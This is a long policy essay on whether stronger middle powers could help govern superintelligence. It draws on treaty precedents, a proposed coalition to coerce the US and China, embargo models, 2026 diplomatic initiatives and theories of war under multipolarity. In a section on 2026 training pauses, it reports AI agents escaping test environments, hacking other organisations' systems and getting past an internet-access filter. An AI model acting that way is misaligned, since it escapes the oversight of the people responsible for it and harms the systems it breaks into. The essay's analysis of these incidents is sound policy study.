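In *The Discursive Process of Legalization*, Deitelhoff (2009) finds this outcome puzzling because states give up a great deal of sovereignty to the court in return for uncertain benefits. She attributes it to persuasion during the negotiations, which changed how states saw their interests. Britain fits this account, since it left the cautious permanent members of the Security Council and joined the group that wanted a strong court. But Britain had also elected a new government in 1997, which may explain the change better.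 France gave its support only after it won the right for new members to exempt themselves from war crimes cases for seven years, which looks more like bargaining than persuasion.

Simmons and Danner (2009) argue instead, in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, that governments join the court to make their promises believable. For example, a government coming out of a civil war, whose own courts nobody trusts, can expose itself to prosecution to show that it means to stop committing atrocities. Both explanations could be right, because this one helps explain why states joined, whereas Deitelhoff is mainly concerned with how negotiators agreed on the statute.

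The court has operated since 2002 and has about 125 members, not including the United States, China, Russia or India. It has had some success against people whose own countries no longer protect them. For example, the Philippines arrested its former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague. The court's warrant for Vladimir Putin has restricted his travel but not brought him to trial. The United States has put sanctions on the court's judges and prosecutors. The middle powers wrote a more impartial rule than the strongest states wanted, but they can't enforce it against those states.

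### The ban on landmines

The campaign against anti-personnel mines began with charities and doctors who treated the victims, most of whom were civilians. When governments tried to tighten the existing rules in 1996, they worked by consensus, so the states most attached to mines could hold the others back, and the new rules fell far short of a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted a complete ban to return within 14 months to sign one. Norway, Austria, Belgium and South Africa helped lead the talks, which allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay of several years. The others refused, and 122 states signed the ban in Ottawa in December 1997 without the United States.

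The mechanism seems to have worked well here. The campaigners gave the negotiators an audience. A Red Cross study had questioned how useful the mines were in battle, which gave both sides independent evidence to argue about. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Even the United States, which never joined, has hardly used the mines since the 1991 Gulf War.

But most of the early members gave up a weapon that they did not expect to need. Finland, which has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, did not join until 2012. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and laid mines over huge areas, the countries nearest to it left the treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland that February. All five are democracies, and several are just the kind of state that Davidson wants to strengthen.

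The countries that left the mine-ban treaty may have been right. If mines along the border make a Russian attack less likely, they might save more lives than they take, and Finland says it will use them only in wartime. But Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty. The withdrawals show that governments can abandon a norm reached by argument when keeping it becomes dangerous, and many governments would be in that position if a rival were about to build superintelligence.

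### The common heritage of the seabed

In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the deep seabed, then thought to hold a fortune in metals, should be the common heritage of mankind. No state would own it, and everyone would share in the proceeds. Three years later the UN General Assembly endorsed the principle with no votes against. Few countries knew whether they would ever mine the seabed, and agreeing did not yet require them to give anything up.

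Negotiating the detailed rules took until 1982. Developing countries, which had the most votes, won an international authority with its own mining company, limits on production, and a duty on private miners to sell their technology to the authority's company and to developing countries. Canada, Australia, Norway, Sweden and several other small and middle powers proposed a compromise that might have kept the United States in, but it failed to win over the Reagan administration. The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to four. The United States voted against it, and Britain and West Germany refused to sign.

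By the early 1990s it was clear that the convention would come into force without most of the countries able to mine the seabed or pay for the authority. A new agreement in 1994 removed the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, and promised the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined. The United States signed the agreement, but its Senate has never ratified the convention. American pressure doesn't fully explain the change, because metal prices had also fallen and many developing countries had lost faith in state planning. Still, the agreement removed the terms that would have cost the richest states most. It kept the ban on owning the seabed, the authority and the idea of sharing the proceeds.

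Even these could fail if seabed mining became profitable. In April 2025 President Trump ordered American officials to speed up licences under American law for mining the international seabed, without waiting for the authority.

### Sharing out space

Space resources, like the seabed before anyone could mine it, are valuable, unowned and out of reach for now. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body as territory. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of it between themselves, when neither could be sure of reaching the Moon first. Two powers were enough to produce a fairly generous rule, which suggests that uncertainty may matter more than the number of powers.

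A toy model shows why. Suppose that *n* powers can either divide space equally now or let the winner of a race take everything. Suppose also that each values a share of space by the square root of its size, because the first few planets matter more to it than the next thousand. A power that expects to win with probability *p* will prefer equal division if

$$p < \sqrt{1/n}$$

With two powers, half of space is worth 71% as much as all of it, so the leader accepts equal division unless it thinks its chance of winning is above 71%. With five powers, that threshold falls to 45%. So when more powers claim a share, the leader will race at a lower chance of winning, unless the others accept smaller shares. If Davidson is right that American companies will probably build superintelligence first, the United States may already be close to preferring to race.

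Governments have become less willing to share the resources of space as mining them has come to seem more realistic. The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied the common heritage principle to the Moon, but fewer than twenty states are parties to it, and none is a leading space power. In 2020 the United States drafted the Artemis Accords, which state that extracting resources in space does not in itself amount to claiming territory. Canada, Japan, Italy, Britain and Australia signed at the start, even though Australia is a party to the Moon Agreement. They had enough standing to press for a wider negotiation, but they accepted the American text because the United States was offering partnership in its Moon programme.

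The people with the most at stake in any division of space haven't been born yet. The American convention faced a similar problem with the states that might later form in the west. George Mason argued that they should join as equals, and that the delegates should not sacrifice what they knew to be right just because it might favour states that did not yet exist. Elster treats this as a genuine appeal to fairness, and it is the kind of argument Davidson hopes for. But when Elbridge Gerry proposed that the new states should never be able to outnumber those on the Atlantic, Roger Sherman argued for treating them well on the more selfish ground that the delegates' own grandchildren might move west.

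### Favours, trades and threats

The same convention shows how badly a bargain among several parties can treat those left out of it. Elster describes the American Constitution as partly a compromise between the slave states and the trading states. Enslaved people had no delegates, and much of the compromise harmed them. The law of the sea is a milder case. Coastal states gave themselves the resources within 200 nautical miles of their shores, which took more than a third of the ocean, and most of its fish and oil, out of the common heritage before anybody shared it. Canada, Australia and Japan gained a great deal, while landlocked countries such as Chad got almost nothing. A deal on AI would follow this pattern if the United States gave its allies cheap access to frontier models and they, in return, stopped objecting to how it treated everyone else.

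If every party must consent, the rule can also be weakened to whatever the least willing one will accept, as happened in the 1996 talks on landmines. Willing states can avoid this by going ahead without the others, as they did with the Ottawa landmine treaty, or by forming a club like the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. This works only if the states outside can't undo the benefits.

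Bargaining can do good even when nobody persuades anybody. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how humanity might arrive at a future nearly as good as possible, which they think would be hard to reach. Everyone might come to agree on what to aim for, but they put more hope in some people agreeing and trading with the rest.

Suppose a government of conservationists wants everything visible in the night sky left untouched, while a government of builders wants to use as much of space as it can. If each controls half of every region, each gets half of what it wants. If they trade, the conservationists can take the visible part, perhaps 1% of the total, and get everything they want, while the builders get the other 99%. If the builders ruled alone, they would gain only that last 1%, and the conservationists would get nothing. This is a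 strong argument for spreading power among people with different values, especially if nobody knows whose values are right.

Threats can destroy these gains. Suppose the builders threaten to do something the conservationists consider ten times as bad as an untouched sky is good. Nine times out of ten the conservationists avert this by conceding almost nothing, and one time in ten the builders carry out the threat. The expected value for the conservationists is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, which is worse for them than if neither the sky nor the builders had existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own summary, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, warns that threats might be hard to prevent and could leave the future worse than nothing.

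A norm of politeness doesn't stop negotiators from making threats, because they can disguise them. In 1787 Gunning Bedford told the large states that the small ones might find a foreign ally, and Gouverneur Morris answered with talk of the sword and the gallows. Both sides later presented these as warnings about what would happen, not what they would do. Davidson's plan for middle powers also depends on threats. Besides diverting chips to China, he suggests they should be able to destroy American data centres if the United States cuts off their access to AI. Governments that could do this would certainly get a hearing, but the talks would have little to do with shared norms.

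A single ruler faces fewer threats but has no need to trade, and could forbid whatever it disapproves of. Forethought adds that a majority could do the same, and compares this to most rich countries' bans on psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider some of the best things money can buy. An assembly of a hundred democracies would have the same problem if it voted on how everyone may use space. For trade to happen, minorities need protection and some resources of their own. Independent states are one way to ensure this, though a good constitution might be another.

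### Many powers or many voices

Much of the moral pressure in these cases came from small states and campaigners with little power. Malta proposed the common heritage principle, Trinidad and Tobago revived the proposal for the court, and campaigners started the movement against landmines. Such voices could still be heard in a world dominated by the United States if that world stayed open, and Americans who care about foreigners could argue with their own government in courts, newspapers and elections. For someone who values the mechanism only because it exposes selfish reasons to criticism, a free press in the dominant country might do more good than making Germany stronger.

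But in Rome and Ottawa the advocates succeeded because independent governments took up their cause and could go ahead when the United States refused. Canada had a diplomatic service, money for conferences and enough security not to fear punishment. If it had needed American permission to run its hospitals, Axworthy might never have sent his invitation. Foreigners also can't vote in the United States, so an American president can ignore their arguments more safely than those of American voters.

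The effect also depends on whether a rule can work without the most powerful states. A court can try a Congolese militia leader without American help, and clearing mines from Cambodia makes people safer even if China keeps its own. A rule about superintelligence that did not bind the country building it would achieve very little. The seabed rules are a closer comparison. A few states had most of the technology and money, so the majority had to rewrite the rules in 1994 to suit those states, even though it had the votes. If the United States produced 99% of world GDP, as in Davidson's scenario, its advantage would be far greater than it was then.

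The best time for middle powers to argue about space or superintelligence is therefore while nobody knows who will win, but governments tend to put off agreements that don't seem urgent. Elster found that countries rarely write new constitutions except in a crisis, when people are less likely to reason calmly and more likely to use threats. A deal reached early would also have to last after one power had pulled ahead. Shared principles alone probably couldn't ensure that, so the weaker parties would need to keep something that the leader still wanted.

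## Can middle powers make the leading states slow down?

The United States and China both want more AI chips, and middle powers supply much of the equipment, memory and materials for making them. Davidson hopes that middle powers would use such leverage to press the two countries to pause or slow down. In late 2025 Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations based in London, published a plan for middle powers to do this even if neither superpower agreed at first. Their plan is the strongest version of the idea because it sets out what a coalition would have to threaten and how large it would have to be.

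### The Vassal's Wager

An earlier paper by the same group, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), explains why middle powers might need such a plan. It assumes that AI will take over most AI research, after which the leader's advantage can only grow. If no international agreement prevents the race, the group expects one of three outcomes: one superpower dominates the world for good, a superpower about to lose starts a war, or people lose control of the AI and die out or never regain power.

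A middle power that is too weak to compete could ally with one superpower and hope that its patron wins. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron must build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's sovereignty, although nothing would force it to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of building it first is 60%, the chances of keeping control and avoiding war are 90% each, and the chance of respecting the ally is 70%. The wager would then have only a 34% chance of success, so it can be likely to fail even when each condition is likely to be met.

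Davidson's own plan is a version of this wager, with guarantees meant to make the patron keep its word. Even a poor wager can be the best option available, so it has to be judged against what a coalition could achieve. Its risk also depends on whether leads keep growing. If rivals could catch up, a middle power betrayed by its patron would have more chances to bargain.

### How the coalition would work

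The proposed treaty would take effect once its signatories together had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, governments could sign to show one another that they were willing to take part, without provoking a superpower or paying for sanctions too weak to work.

The population threshold would be hard for democracies to reach. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce around 30% of world GDP but have only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India to join, or several countries as large as Indonesia and Brazil. The V-Dem Institute rates both India and Indonesia as electoral autocracies, so democracies probably couldn't bring the treaty into force by themselves.

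Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and imports of AI services from them. The proposal cites the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons as precedents for using trade this way. To escape the restrictions, a country would have to accept inspections and limits on AI research, like those Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI. Staying out would become more expensive as more countries joined.

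Countries that stayed out and continued dangerous research would face penalties that grew with the danger. Tighter export controls would come first, followed by targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would agree beforehand which kind of research triggers which penalty, and would impose it together. In extreme cases they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence, which might mean sabotage or military strikes.

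The authors also argue that acting together would help middle powers withstand retaliation. If the United States responded with tariffs, it would have to spread them over the whole coalition, so no single country would bear them all. The authors hope that the superpowers would eventually see an advantage in joining. If China joined first, for example, the United States would face both China and the coalition, and China would be in the same position if the United States joined first. Middle powers would therefore only need to make joining look better than staying out, without having to defeat either superpower.

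The paper acknowledges that this depends on acting early. A government that believes it is close to superintelligence and expects to win everything may put up with a few years of isolation to get there.

### Leicht's objections

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan "admirably honest" about what it would take to change AI development from outside, but thinks these requirements show that it can't work. Countries with very different politics would have to stake everything on it, with no way to back out. The United States could offer great rewards to any member that left, and it would gain more from a defection the more the coalition threatened American interests.

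Leicht also thinks the plan works against the national interest of the countries that would carry it out. Their governments are short of money and influence, and want to use what they have for their own citizens. If an adviser told Dutch ministers to use up their hold over ASML on a global mission, they would stop listening to that adviser on everything else. Leicht thinks this is already happening to European safety advocates. Officials notice that they have been slow to support European computing centres and frontier models for fear of adding a competitor to the race.

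Safety advocates can reply that superintelligence might kill Dutch people too, so preventing it is in the national interest. Leicht answers that nobody has made much progress in persuading a government of this. His objection is therefore a prediction about how governments will behave, not a reason to think that the world would be worse off if they behaved differently.

Leicht's third objection is that many Americans would see the plan as an attempt by foreigners to regulate American companies without asking American voters, and he thinks they would be right. American safety advocates are already accused of importing European regulation. If the plan became famous, one or two media campaigns could discredit their whole cause in the United States. This might be the most serious objection from an impartial point of view, because a failed attempt at coercion could also destroy the chance of a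 slowdown that Americans chose for themselves.

Leicht also distrusts milder methods. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and a developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask the American government to intervene. He thinks foreign rules influence companies most when officials settle them quietly, as they did with European privacy law, but AI now has the attention of presidents. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives some support to his view of Europe's position. European governments promised to buy large volumes of American AI chips and invest hundreds of billions of euros in the United States to avoid higher tariffs and export controls, and CERRE describes these promises as shaping European AI policy.

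Leicht thinks safety advocates should help middle powers prepare for AI they can't control, for example by building defences against its misuse. He argues that this is also safety work, since desperate or collapsing states would make the development of superintelligence more dangerous for everyone.

### The authors' replies

Alex Amadori answered a reader who raised two similar objections online. The first was that American or Chinese leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous economic costs. Amadori found this reasonable and said it was why the plan includes more extreme measures. He would be surprised if a coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use any of its penalties. He thought economic pressure could at least slow the superpowers down while middle powers got more serious about military deterrence.

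The reader also pointed out that Washington could pressure members one at a time. Amadori conceded that the first version of the plan doesn't deal with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. But if South Korea left, the coalition would have to punish the country whose memory chips it needed most, while the United States rewarded that country for leaving.

Amadori ultimately relies on governments' convictions to hold the coalition together. He thinks it would be hard to tempt away a government that expected superintelligence to bring either extinction or the end of its country's independence. But fear of extinction would be the stronger bond, because no American guarantee would satisfy a government that expected everybody to die, while one that mainly feared American domination might be won over.

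### How much time an embargo would buy

The strength of the plan's economic threat depends on how much damage it would do to AI development. There seems to be no published study of how quickly a chip embargo would slow AI progress, but a simple model gives a rough idea.

Let *g* be the factor by which the world's stock of AI chips grows each year, and *s* the factor by which better methods reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability. Effective computing power, which combines the two, grows by a factor of *gs* a year. If the supply of new chips stopped completely, it would grow only by *s*. Progress that would otherwise have taken *T* years would then take

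$$T' = T\left(1 + \frac{\ln g}{\ln s}\right)$$

Stanford HAI's figure for *g* is 3.3. Scher and colleagues estimate that *s* is about 3, while the highest estimate that Barnett cites is 60. An embargo on chipmaking machines alone would do less, because existing factories would keep working. If they made as many AI chips each year as they did last year, the results would be:

| What stops | Time needed for two years' progress if *s* = 3 | Time needed if *s* = 60 |
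|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 years | 2 years |
| New chipmaking machines | 3.1 years | 2.3 years |
| All new AI chips | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

So at the slower rate of software progress, a complete embargo would delay developments that would otherwise have taken two years by about two more years. At the faster rate, the delay would be about seven months. An embargo is therefore least effective when better software is driving an intelligence explosion, which is when people would most want a pause.

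The model leaves out several things. Factories could switch from phone processors to AI chips, and engineers could design chips that do more with the same machines, so an embargo on machines might have less effect than the table suggests. The Dutch could strengthen the embargo by also refusing to service the machines they have sold. Researchers need chips for their experiments, so software progress would probably slow down too. But an embargo limits the total supply of computing power, and most chips are not being used for the largest training run. A government that cared enough could take chips from commercial customers and keep training bigger models for some time.

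The superpowers would also start building replacements. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that they would have domestic supply chains within "a handful of years". The Bennett School (2026) gives a small precedent from 2019, when Japan restricted exports of some chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines are much harder to copy than chemicals, and ASML needed decades to develop them, though advanced AI might speed up the work.

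The most likely result is a delay of a few months to a couple of years, after which the threat is gone. The delay could help a great deal if the United States and China used it to negotiate, or if researchers were close to knowing how to align a superintelligence. If everyone used it to build new factories, the world would have more producers of advanced chips, and a later halt would be harder to monitor.

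### Who would pay, and who would gain

ASML sold about €28 billion of machines and services in 2024, equal to roughly 2.5% of Dutch GDP, although some of this money goes to foreign suppliers. Losing those sales would be a large loss for one country but a small one for a coalition that shared it. The indirect costs would be much larger. American companies buy few lithography machines for AI chips, while Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers buy them and make the chips that American companies use. An embargo aimed at the United States would therefore hit Taiwan and South Korea first, and the coalition needs both as members.

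Washington could also retaliate. It could withhold the American parts in ASML's machines, such as the light source components that come from San Diego, or cut off AI models or military protection. Leicht calls it "economically suicidal" for countries in the chip supply chain to use their position to halt AI. In an earlier essay on middle powers' lack of awareness of AI, he describes Dutch export controls as an "appealing desperation move".

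However, a middle power will sometimes accept heavy costs to defy the United States. After trade talks failed in August 2026, the United States put a 50% tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada matched it, according to GZERO Media. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Washington had demanded limits on Canada's freedom to make other trade alliances. But Canada was protecting its own independence, a motive that voters readily understand.

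The coalition would also struggle to put equal pressure on both superpowers. The Netherlands already stops China from buying its most advanced lithography machines, so a new ban on those machines would slow American companies and hardly affect Chinese ones. Americans would see this as siding with China. The coalition could hurt China too, by cutting off older machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory. But American export controls have given China years of practice in replacing foreign equipment, so it might recover sooner than the United States. The United States would start with about six times as many chips, which would protect its lead for a while, but a president who feared losing that lead would have another reason to fight the embargo instead of negotiating.

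Middle powers also lack some of what MIRI's governance team thinks a coalition needs to enforce a lasting halt. Without the United States, they would have the best chip factories and chipmaking machines, but Nvidia would still design the chips and American companies would still own most of the data centres.

### What middle powers have asked for

The largest joint initiative by middle powers so far was much more cautious. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal to govern the most advanced models, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three demands:

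- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluation by experts who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
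- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

The initial signatories were leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain, but also Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, which are not liberal democracies. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) also counts Singapore as a non-democracy. The United States and China did not sign. Neither did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India, as Stanciuc noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Of the main countries that control chokepoints in the chip supply chain, only the Netherlands signed.

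These signatories would fall well short of the Conjecture and ControlAI threshold. Even if the Commission's signature counted for the whole EU, they would have about a quarter of the world's GDP but less than a tenth of its people. They also promised much less than that treaty would require. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

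The organisers decided not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to the Greek outlet Infocom, which drew on an interview Stubb gave to Politico. Stubb wanted to build momentum and hoped that the United States and China would eventually join. He would like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left its form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. This approach is sensible if the aim is a wide agreement, but it meant that 20 governments spoke together without asking for a slowdown or a pause, just after several AI companies had reported that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers.

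Some critics preferred law enforcement to diplomacy. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, said that a treaty would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end reckless behaviour, and that European law and laws against hacking already offer a way to hold developers liable.

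The EU has had more means to try this since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU or order the company to withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $70 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $2.1 billion, which is enough to matter but hardly enough to stop a company that thinks it is about to build superintelligence. The Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, but a developer could keep its most advanced system for internal research, where an intelligence explosion would begin, and never offer it to Europeans.

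### Paris, London and the G20

France's absence from the Call was the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, France produced its own text. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together for the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Seven companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They agreed to disclose known risks and plan how to shut down their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Evaluations are to cover misuse and loss of control, and the less sensitive results are to go into a public directory.

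Macron's Paris Call went further than the September appeal by getting American companies to accept shutdown mechanisms. But his office announced no timetable or sanctions, and companies could still decide never to use the mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the text lacks enforcement power.

Britain didn't join the September appeal, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham took part in the Paris meeting. He has promised to lead work on a global AI agreement and plans to make AI a main focus when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so Britain could at least bring them to a meeting with the countries that signed the Call. Støre has also asked for the G20's help, but he would need British officials to take up a text their government didn't sign.

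On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers cooperation on computing infrastructure, military AI, safety testing, governance and research. It creates no legal obligations and doesn't mention slowing AI down.

The superpowers have offered little encouragement. At the UN in September, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on nothing significant, according to Rachman's column in The Straits Times. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told GZERO Media that middle powers have little means of forcing the United States or China to change their minds and would have to persuade them.

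### What did stop training in 2026

Companies paused some of their training several times in 2026 after accidents, without a treaty. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

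OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by pausing the training of its most capable models. Reuters later reported that the company had shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

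The companies did not cite fear of foreign governments as a reason. If anything, the companies influenced the two leaders. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb had acted because people from AI companies had expressed concern to them, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had publicly called for slower development a few days before the appeal.

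Each company decided what to stop and when to start again, though, and most of the known pauses lasted weeks. The events of 2026 therefore show that frightening accidents can start a pause, but not that they can make it last. A company that stops alone risks losing customers and researchers to its rivals, so it has a reason to resume as soon as it can defend doing so. Stopping for years would probably require governments to make every leading developer stop at once.

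Middle powers could help without coercing anyone. An independent institute in London or Singapore could investigate an accident and publish findings that an American company could not suppress. European regulators could require all developers to meet the same conditions before selling a model, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Trusted inspectors from a third country might also make a deal between the United States and China easier to verify. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told GZERO Media that middle powers do best when they choose narrow issues and avoid direct confrontation. These tasks all fit that description and mostly require skilled staff and access to models.

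### Whether they would choose a pause or access

Greater strength would help middle powers press for a pause only if they wanted one, and so far most have wanted access to AI more. The Call's signatories asked for better oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI's benefits. The Paris text says advanced AI should be "widely available to all". Davidson's essay for Forethought proposes using American dependence on allies mainly to secure frontier AI for them.

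The United Arab Emirates, which signed the September appeal, used its leverage to get more AI sooner. According to Chatham House, its money, energy resources and geopolitical position won it access to advanced models and a place in the American data-centre network. Leicht thinks the country even negotiated a change in American chip export rules.

The countries best placed to obstruct AI development also have some of the strongest reasons not to. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea sell the machines and chips that AI companies need, so a pause would hurt their most successful industries. Countries that expect to lose most from AI often have nothing to withhold. Leicht expects middle powers to try to halt AI if they feel threatened and have no better options left. If he is right, making them richer and more secure could reduce their interest in forcing a pause even as it made them more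 able to force one.

The two aims are sometimes compatible. A halt to training more capable models would not prevent Canada from using existing ones, and it would stop the gap between Canada and the leaders from growing. Middle powers could therefore ask for both access to existing models and a pause in training more capable ones, which would serve their own interests as well as everyone else's. But if the Netherlands had already stopped its exports to get access for Europe, it would have little leverage left to demand a pause.

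On present evidence, stronger middle powers would probably add modest pressure on the leading states to slow down. That pressure could be decisive if Washington and Beijing were already close to a deal, or if an accident had left one of them undecided. It would have little effect on a government that expected to have superintelligence within a year. Helping middle powers test models, investigate accidents and keep their place in the chip supply chain would make useful pressure more likely. Helping them build frontier models would do less to bring about a pause, because they would then have to stop their own projects too.

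## Do more powers mean more war?

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson puts war first among the possible downsides of strengthening middle powers, but he doesn't explain why it would become more likely. One reason is that a country strong enough to defy the United States or China is usually also strong enough to attack another country. The treaty that Conjecture and ControlAI propose, for example, would let its members respond to dangerous AI research with military strikes. But weak middle powers could also make war more likely, because aggressors prefer to attack countries they expect to beat.

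### Two powers, several or one

Political scientists have disagreed about the safest number of great powers since at least the 1960s. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of powers rose from two to several. With only two powers, every dispute sets the same sides against each other, but with several, a state's opponent on trade may be its ally on security. Each state also has to divide its attention among several rivals, which makes an arms race between any two less likely. Deutsch and Singer note that their argument leaves out radical changes in weapons, which transformative AI might well bring. They also point to evidence that a world of many powers may not last, such as the fall in the number of Italian city states from 70 or 80 in 1300 to only ten by 1527.

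In *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, published the same year, Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two powers is safer than one with several. Each knows whom to watch, while a state with several rivals is more likely to misjudge one of them. Each superpower can also manage without any particular ally, so it can risk restraining one that behaves recklessly. The United States did this in 1956, when it made Britain and France give up their invasion of Egypt over the Suez Canal. That example counts against strengthening middle-power democracies, because two of them had helped to start the war.

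After the Soviet Union collapsed, William Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that a single dominant power is safer still. No other state can hope to overtake it, so none fights it for leadership, and the lesser powers have little reason to fear one another. Nuno Monteiro (2011) replied in *Unrest Assured* that this peace extends only to the great powers. A small state that resists the dominant one has no other great power to protect it, so it may seek nuclear weapons, and the dominant state may attack it first. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. Stronger middle powers might prevent some such wars. Germany, France and Canada opposed the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 but couldn't stop it. Other middle powers, including Britain and Australia, sent troops to join it.

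### Counting the pairs

*N* powers form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs that could go to war, so two powers form one pair and seven form 21. If every pair had a 0.5% chance of war each year, the chance of at least one war in fifty years would be 22% with two powers and more than 99% with seven.

But if Deutsch and Singer are right about attention, the risk for each pair would fall as the number of powers rose. Each of seven powers could give any one rival only a sixth of the attention it would give a single enemy. Let *p* be the yearly risk of war between two powers that have only each other to watch, and let *k* measure how strongly that risk depends on attention. For small risks, the total is then about

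$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2} \times \frac{p}{(N-1)^k}$$

If attention makes no difference (*k* = 0), seven powers face 21 times the risk that two do. If the risk is proportional to attention (*k* = 1), they face 3.5 times the risk. If war requires the attention of both sides, so that halving it on each side cuts the risk to a quarter (*k* = 2), seven powers face about 40% less risk than two. Nobody knows the value of *k*, so we can't tell from the number of pairs alone whether more powers would mean more war.

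The pairs also differ a great deal. Among the United States, China, Britain, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea, 15 of the 21 pairs consist of two democracies, and the other six all include China. Making Canada stronger would change only how it might fare in a conflict, not the number of pairs, because these countries already exist.

### Wars since 1815

*Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (Singer, Bremer and Stuckey, 1972) compares how unequal the major powers were, at five-year intervals between 1820 and 1965, with how much war followed. It estimates each state's power from its population, industry and military strength, and measures war in nation-months (one country at war for one month). In the nineteenth century there was less war when power was evenly spread, but in the twentieth there was less when a few states held most of it.

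In *Bipolarity and War* (1984), Wayman suspected that researchers had confused the distribution of power with the pattern of alliances. Using much of the same data, he found almost no correlation between the two. He called power bipolar when the two strongest states had more than half of all the major powers' capabilities. Power was more widely spread in about a third of the years, and 27% of the wars began in those years, slightly fewer than chance would predict. But three-quarters of those wars were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of the wars under bipolar power were small. On this evidence, spreading power more widely does not make wars more frequent, but it may make them much bigger. From an impartial point of view, the size of wars matters more than their number, since one world war can kill more people than dozens of small wars.

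Alliances showed a different pattern. In the twentieth century, war tended to be less common when the major powers became less divided into two blocs. In the nineteenth century, it tended to be more common, perhaps because states that expected a war left their alliances to keep their options open. Wayman concludes that the safest arrangement in the modern era may be two dominant powers with many alliances and friendships across the two camps. States outside the camps can mediate, as France did when it offered Paris for talks between the United States and North Vietnam in 1968. If he is right, it would be safer to help Germany and Japan disagree with Washington than to help them match its armed forces.

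These results are fragile. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (1975), in *Measuring Systemic Polarity*, counted the pairs of alliance groups worldwide and found that more pairs tended to precede more war. Wayman objects that this method counted a group of Finland and Mongolia in 1960 as equal to NATO. That one group raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55. He also cites work by Charles Ostrom and John Aldrich suggesting that the number of independent powers may not matter much.

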